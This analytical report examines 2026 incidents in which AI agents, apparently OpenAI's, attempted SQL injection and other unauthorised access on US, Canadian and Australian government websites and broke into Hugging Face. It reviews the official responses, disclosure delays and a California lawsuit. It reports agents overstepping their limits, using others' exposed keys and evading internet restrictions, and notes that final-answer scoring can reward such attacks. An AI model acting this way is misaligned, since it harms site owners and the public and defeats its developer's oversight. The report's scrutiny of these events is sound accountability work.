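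It would also be hard to stop the traffic without inconveniencing other people. Schmitz and colleagues find that governments can restrict demand, for example with fees or limits on request rates, much faster than they can add capacity, but that these restrictions often make services less accessible. A limit on requests per visitor at the Department of Education would have treated the Portuguese archive as a single visitor, and could have stopped it from saving pages for people with no connection to the agents. The department could instead require users to register for a key, but agents had already tried to get one from the Bureau of Economic Analysis with a disposable email address.

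## How did the governments and OpenAI respond?

Within about a day of hearing from Transluce, both governments said they had found no sign of a break-in or other harm, but neither explained what it had checked. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. As of October 1, it had neither accepted nor denied responsibility for the attempts on the two sites.

### How long the warnings took

Transluce told the Department of Education about the attempted injection on Friday, September 25. It told the Canadian government about the attempts on Library and Archives Canada on Monday, September 28, according to Reuters and The Canadian Press. Canada issued a reassuring public statement on September 29, and Transluce published its report on September 30.

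In two Australian cases, by comparison, the warning came from OpenAI. Prime Minister Albanese said officials learned of the Medicare intrusion almost three months after it happened (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The other case, on a New South Wales government website, also dates from June, and OpenAI reported it to the state at the start of October.

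| Incident (2026) | Known source of the warning | Time from incident to warning |
|---|---|---|
| Library and Archives Canada, May 28 | Transluce | 123 days |
| Library and Archives Canada, June 9 | Transluce | 111 days |
| US Department of Education, June 17 | Transluce | 100 days |
| Medicare statistics portal, June 18 | OpenAI | Almost three months |
| New South Wales government website, June | OpenAI | Three to four months |

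Transluce, a small lab using public records, took about as long as OpenAI, which held the full records of its own agents. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had to search everything its agents had done, while Transluce could follow leads that other researchers had already found. But searching doesn't explain the whole delay in the Medicare case, because OpenAI knew about that intrusion in mid-August and took roughly another month to tell the Australian government.

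The delay did no known harm at the two North American sites, since the attempts apparently failed. But it may have made the attempts harder to investigate, because organisations often delete detailed server logs after a few months.

### The Department of Education's comment

The department responded the same day Transluce contacted it. According to the Associated Press, a spokesperson said the department's "system operations reviews" had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases". Cable and colleagues write that the department had observed no impact on its services. The spokesperson's statement is more informative because it also covers the databases, which an intruder could copy without slowing the website down.

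"Impact" is still vague, though it most naturally means an outage, a slowdown or altered data. The spokesperson could truthfully have said there was no impact even if an injection had succeeded but left the database unchanged. The reply that Arquivo.pt saved is therefore better evidence that the injection failed.

The department could have checked carefully and still answered the same day. Transluce's captures give the time of the request to the second, so an employee with access to the June logs could have found it in minutes. But the spokesperson's published comment does not make clear whether anyone looked. "System operations reviews" could mean a search for this particular request or the department's routine monitoring, which would be more likely to pick up an outage than a single failed query.

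The comment also doesn't make clear whether the department had noticed the 200,000 requests in June. If it hadn't, it might miss a larger collection effort in the future.

### Canada's statement

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said there was "no indication that government systems have been compromised at this time" in its *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026). It said that public government websites routinely receive automated and potentially malicious requests, which do not in themselves indicate a successful attack. It also said it was working with other parts of government to assess the information in the reports. The statement does not mention Library and Archives Canada or OpenAI.

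The centre issued the statement a day after Transluce's warning, while it was still assessing the reports, so "at this time" refers to what officials knew before they had finished. The lack of evidence could mean that staff had examined the relevant logs and found nothing, or that nobody had examined them yet.

The archive's server and database logs for May 28 and June 9 could show what happened to the 13 hostile queries, so checking them would have been the most useful check. The centre did not say whether anyone had done so. BetaKit's *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (2026) reports that Transluce had alerted the centre, so the staff who run the search tool may have heard about the queries later than the centre did.

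The centre's point about routine attacks is correct and gives Canadians good reason not to panic. But it has little bearing on whether these queries worked, because failed attacks on other pages would not make a weak search tool safer.

The centre also said its defence tools are designed to detect and block malicious activity from any source, but it did not say that they had done so in this case. The queries could have failed without the centre's tools intervening if the archive's search tool simply treated the hostile text as search terms.

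An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had given an initial briefing to the Canadian officials "conducting the government's review", a detail the centre had left out. Canada was therefore hearing from the most obvious suspect as well as reading Transluce's evidence. The review's findings would be far more useful than the centre's first-day statement.

### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI said in its own disclosure on September 25 that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two SEC websites and with data from the Census Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department.

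News organisations described this in quite different ways. The Associated Press reported that the agents had accessed publicly available information. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reported that the agents had gained access to the agencies' websites "in unauthorized ways", and that the agencies said no private data was exposed. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent can collect public data by a route that the site's owner forbids. However, readers of the second could easily imagine a break-in, and OpenAI said it had not found one at the SEC.

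OpenAI said it found no use of SEC credentials, no changes to the SEC's data or systems, and no evidence of a vulnerability. In the Associated Press account, the denial about credentials covers only the SEC, so it does not address the Census Bureau, where Transluce found apparent attempts to use other people's exposed keys.

Transluce announced the attempted injection at the Department of Education on the same day, separately from this disclosure. It had already told OpenAI about some of its findings on government websites, and OpenAI said it was reviewing Transluce's report.

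OpenAI told Reuters that it was "aware of reports" that its models had tried to get public information from the Canadian government's websites. This statement did not confirm the reports. It also described the activity only by its apparent goal, without mentioning that the reports concerned attempted hacking.

OpenAI was much more direct about Australia. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated September 28, it acknowledges that in June its models accessed Australian government websites in ways "they were not authorised to". It attributes the activity to internal training and evaluation, and apologises for the access and for how it handled the matter afterwards. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI accepted it should have done more to notify the Australian government promptly.

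That apology makes it somewhat less likely that OpenAI was hiding a confirmed link to the North American attempts. OpenAI had just admitted to breaking into a Medicare portal, so it would have lost little by also admitting to a failed injection on a school-statistics site. It probably had not finished checking.

But we shouldn't read too much into the contrast. OpenAI apologised to Australia only after the prime minister had announced the intrusion, when it could no longer plausibly deny it. Nobody outside OpenAI had comparable proof about the other two sites, so the company's lawyers would have had reason to prefer silence until someone did.

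The briefing to Canadian officials is weak evidence too. OpenAI said that notifying an organisation does not mean a security incident occurred, since it may only be pointing out a design problem or a weakness the organisation would want to fix. OpenAI could also have briefed Canada because Canada asked.

### The search through 50 petabytes

OpenAI was by then searching its records for earlier misbehaviour by its agents. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*, gives the amount of data as 50 petabytes (about 50 million gigabytes) and the cost as over $500,000 a day. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, gives the same figures. At that rate, a month of searching costs at least $15 million.

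OpenAI said that one person reading nonstop at 240 words a minute would need about 66 million years to read all this data if it were plain English text. That figure is correct if each word takes up six characters, including the space after it. The company is using AI for most of the sifting, and planned to add more computing power as it improved the process.

OpenAI has a fair excuse for slow progress because the search is so large. It has a weaker excuse for not answering questions about a known request, because it would need to search only a tiny part of its records, provided it had kept them in a searchable form.

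OpenAI was working backwards through the records month by month, and the New South Wales case suggests that it had reached at least some of the June records by the end of September. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI discovered on September 29 that its agents had accessed a state government website and historical non-public data on bushfires without authorisation. It told the state government and Australia's signals-intelligence agency after a 48-hour review. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) covered the disclosure on October 2. The website was the sixth Australian government site whose owners OpenAI had notified since the start of September.

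A general search could still have missed the attempts on the two North American sites, even if OpenAI's agents made them. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was looking for cases where models accessed and changed websites, or took actions involving passwords, access keys or other sensitive credentials. Those two criteria would not have found the failed SQL injection at the Department of Education, because it changed nothing and needed no password, though OpenAI may well have used other criteria too.

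OpenAI's policy on warnings has a similar gap. The company said it errs on the side of notifying an organisation when its models' activity "exposes a potential security vulnerability", even if the information may have been public. An injection that fails against a well-defended site exposes no vulnerability, so OpenAI could have found the attempts and told neither government without breaking its policy.

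There is a decent case for that policy. Government security staff have little use for a notice about every crude query that their defences have already stopped, and too many notices could make them miss the serious ones. But the public then learns about failed attempts only when outsiders happen to find them, even though such attempts are good evidence of how agents behave. OpenAI has promised to publish what it learns about agents' behaviour and weaknesses in its safeguards. If it includes the number of failed attacks and the number of runs it searched, outsiders could estimate how often its agents try to break into websites.

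### Ending internet access during training

On October 23, OpenAI announced that it would no longer let its most advanced ("frontier") models access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

If the agents on the two government sites were OpenAI models in training, this rule would have prevented their ordinary requests as well as the hacking attempts. It might not have helped if the agents were being tested after training or were working for a customer. OpenAI's apology to Australia mentions evaluation as well as training, but the change Campbell describes applies only to training.

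The rule also needs technical controls that agents can't get around, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to have internet access either.

A harder problem is that the rule does not change what a model learns. OpenAI could train agents on saved copies of websites, where an injection harms nobody. But if the scorer still checks only the final answer, a model could learn that an injection is worth trying, and then try it on real websites after its release. To protect real websites after release, OpenAI would also have to penalise attempted attacks in its scoring, or otherwise train the model to stop when ordinary methods fail.

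### Australia's inquiry and California's lawsuit

Australia, where agents had got in, responded more forcefully than Canada or the US Department of Education. According to Bot Mutiny, the government ordered departments and agencies to review their ageing technology so they could reduce the number of old systems an agent might break into. A parliamentary committee on AI also arranged for executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google to appear before it in Sydney on October 6.

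Taking inventory of old systems is sensible no matter who runs the agents. The Department of Education was apparently unharmed because its site could withstand a well-known type of attack, and governments have more control over their own software than over a foreign company's training methods. But this approach also makes the public pay to defend websites against experiments that private companies chose to run.

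On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

Foreseeability is a very different test from the one in American and Canadian hacking laws, which generally require a prosecutor to show that somebody intended the offence. A developer may have had good reason to expect that its agents might attack someone, even if it didn't want them to. That describes these incidents much better than deliberate hacking by a person does.

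The attempted injection at the Department of Education happened 22 days before the Hugging Face attack began. It helps California as a warning only if OpenAI knew about it, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI knew in June, even if its agents were responsible. The German wiki is more promising evidence. Visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses were reading it from June 21, more than two weeks before the attack, which suggests that somebody at the company had noticed its agents misbehaving on the web.

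OpenAI could argue that posting messages on a neglected wiki is very different from breaking into another company's servers, and that it could not reasonably have predicted the break-in from the posts. The strength of that argument would depend on what OpenAI's staff had seen in the agents' records by early July.

A win for California would not make OpenAI liable for the two attempts on government sites. A plaintiff would have to prove that OpenAI ran the agents, and would then have trouble showing any damage, since both governments have said they found none. A win would have more effect on developers' decisions before they run agents. If courts hold developers responsible for foreseeable attacks, a company that learns of a failed injection will have a stronger reason to fix the cause, because a later victim could use its inaction as evidence.

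### Canada's intrusions in November

Canada announced a more serious set of incidents on November 30. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) reports that unauthorised activity had been detected inside government networks over the previous several weeks. The government said malicious actors using AI-enabled tools appeared to be responsible. It warned that it might take some public pages and services offline while it installed security patches, and promised to notify people and organisations whose information had been affected.

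One of the affected systems issues export permits. Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach in that system on November 25, shut it down and restored it three days later, according to ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026). The government did not identify the attackers or say whether they had taken any information. Britain and the European Commission had also reported AI-assisted attacks that autumn, but Canada did not link its case to those attacks.

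Nothing public connects these intrusions to the earlier queries at Library and Archives Canada, and they are not evidence that those queries worked. Canada blamed the November breach of its networks on people using AI to attack it. In May and June, agents that were probably looking up divorce records had sent 13 hostile queries to the archive's public search tool, apparently without success.

Outsiders can't check the government's explanation of the November activity. A criminal's AI tool and a research agent that nobody told to attack could use the same techniques and might look much alike in a server log. The target gives some support to the government's view, since an agent looking for public statistics would have little reason to enter a system for export permits. Investigators may also have seen undisclosed signs of a human attacker.

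The November announcement gives a reason to discount one part of Canada's September statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's assurance about its "world-class cyber defence tools". The assurance first appeared alongside the news that there was no indication of a compromise. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat repeated it word for word in the November announcement that somebody had got in.
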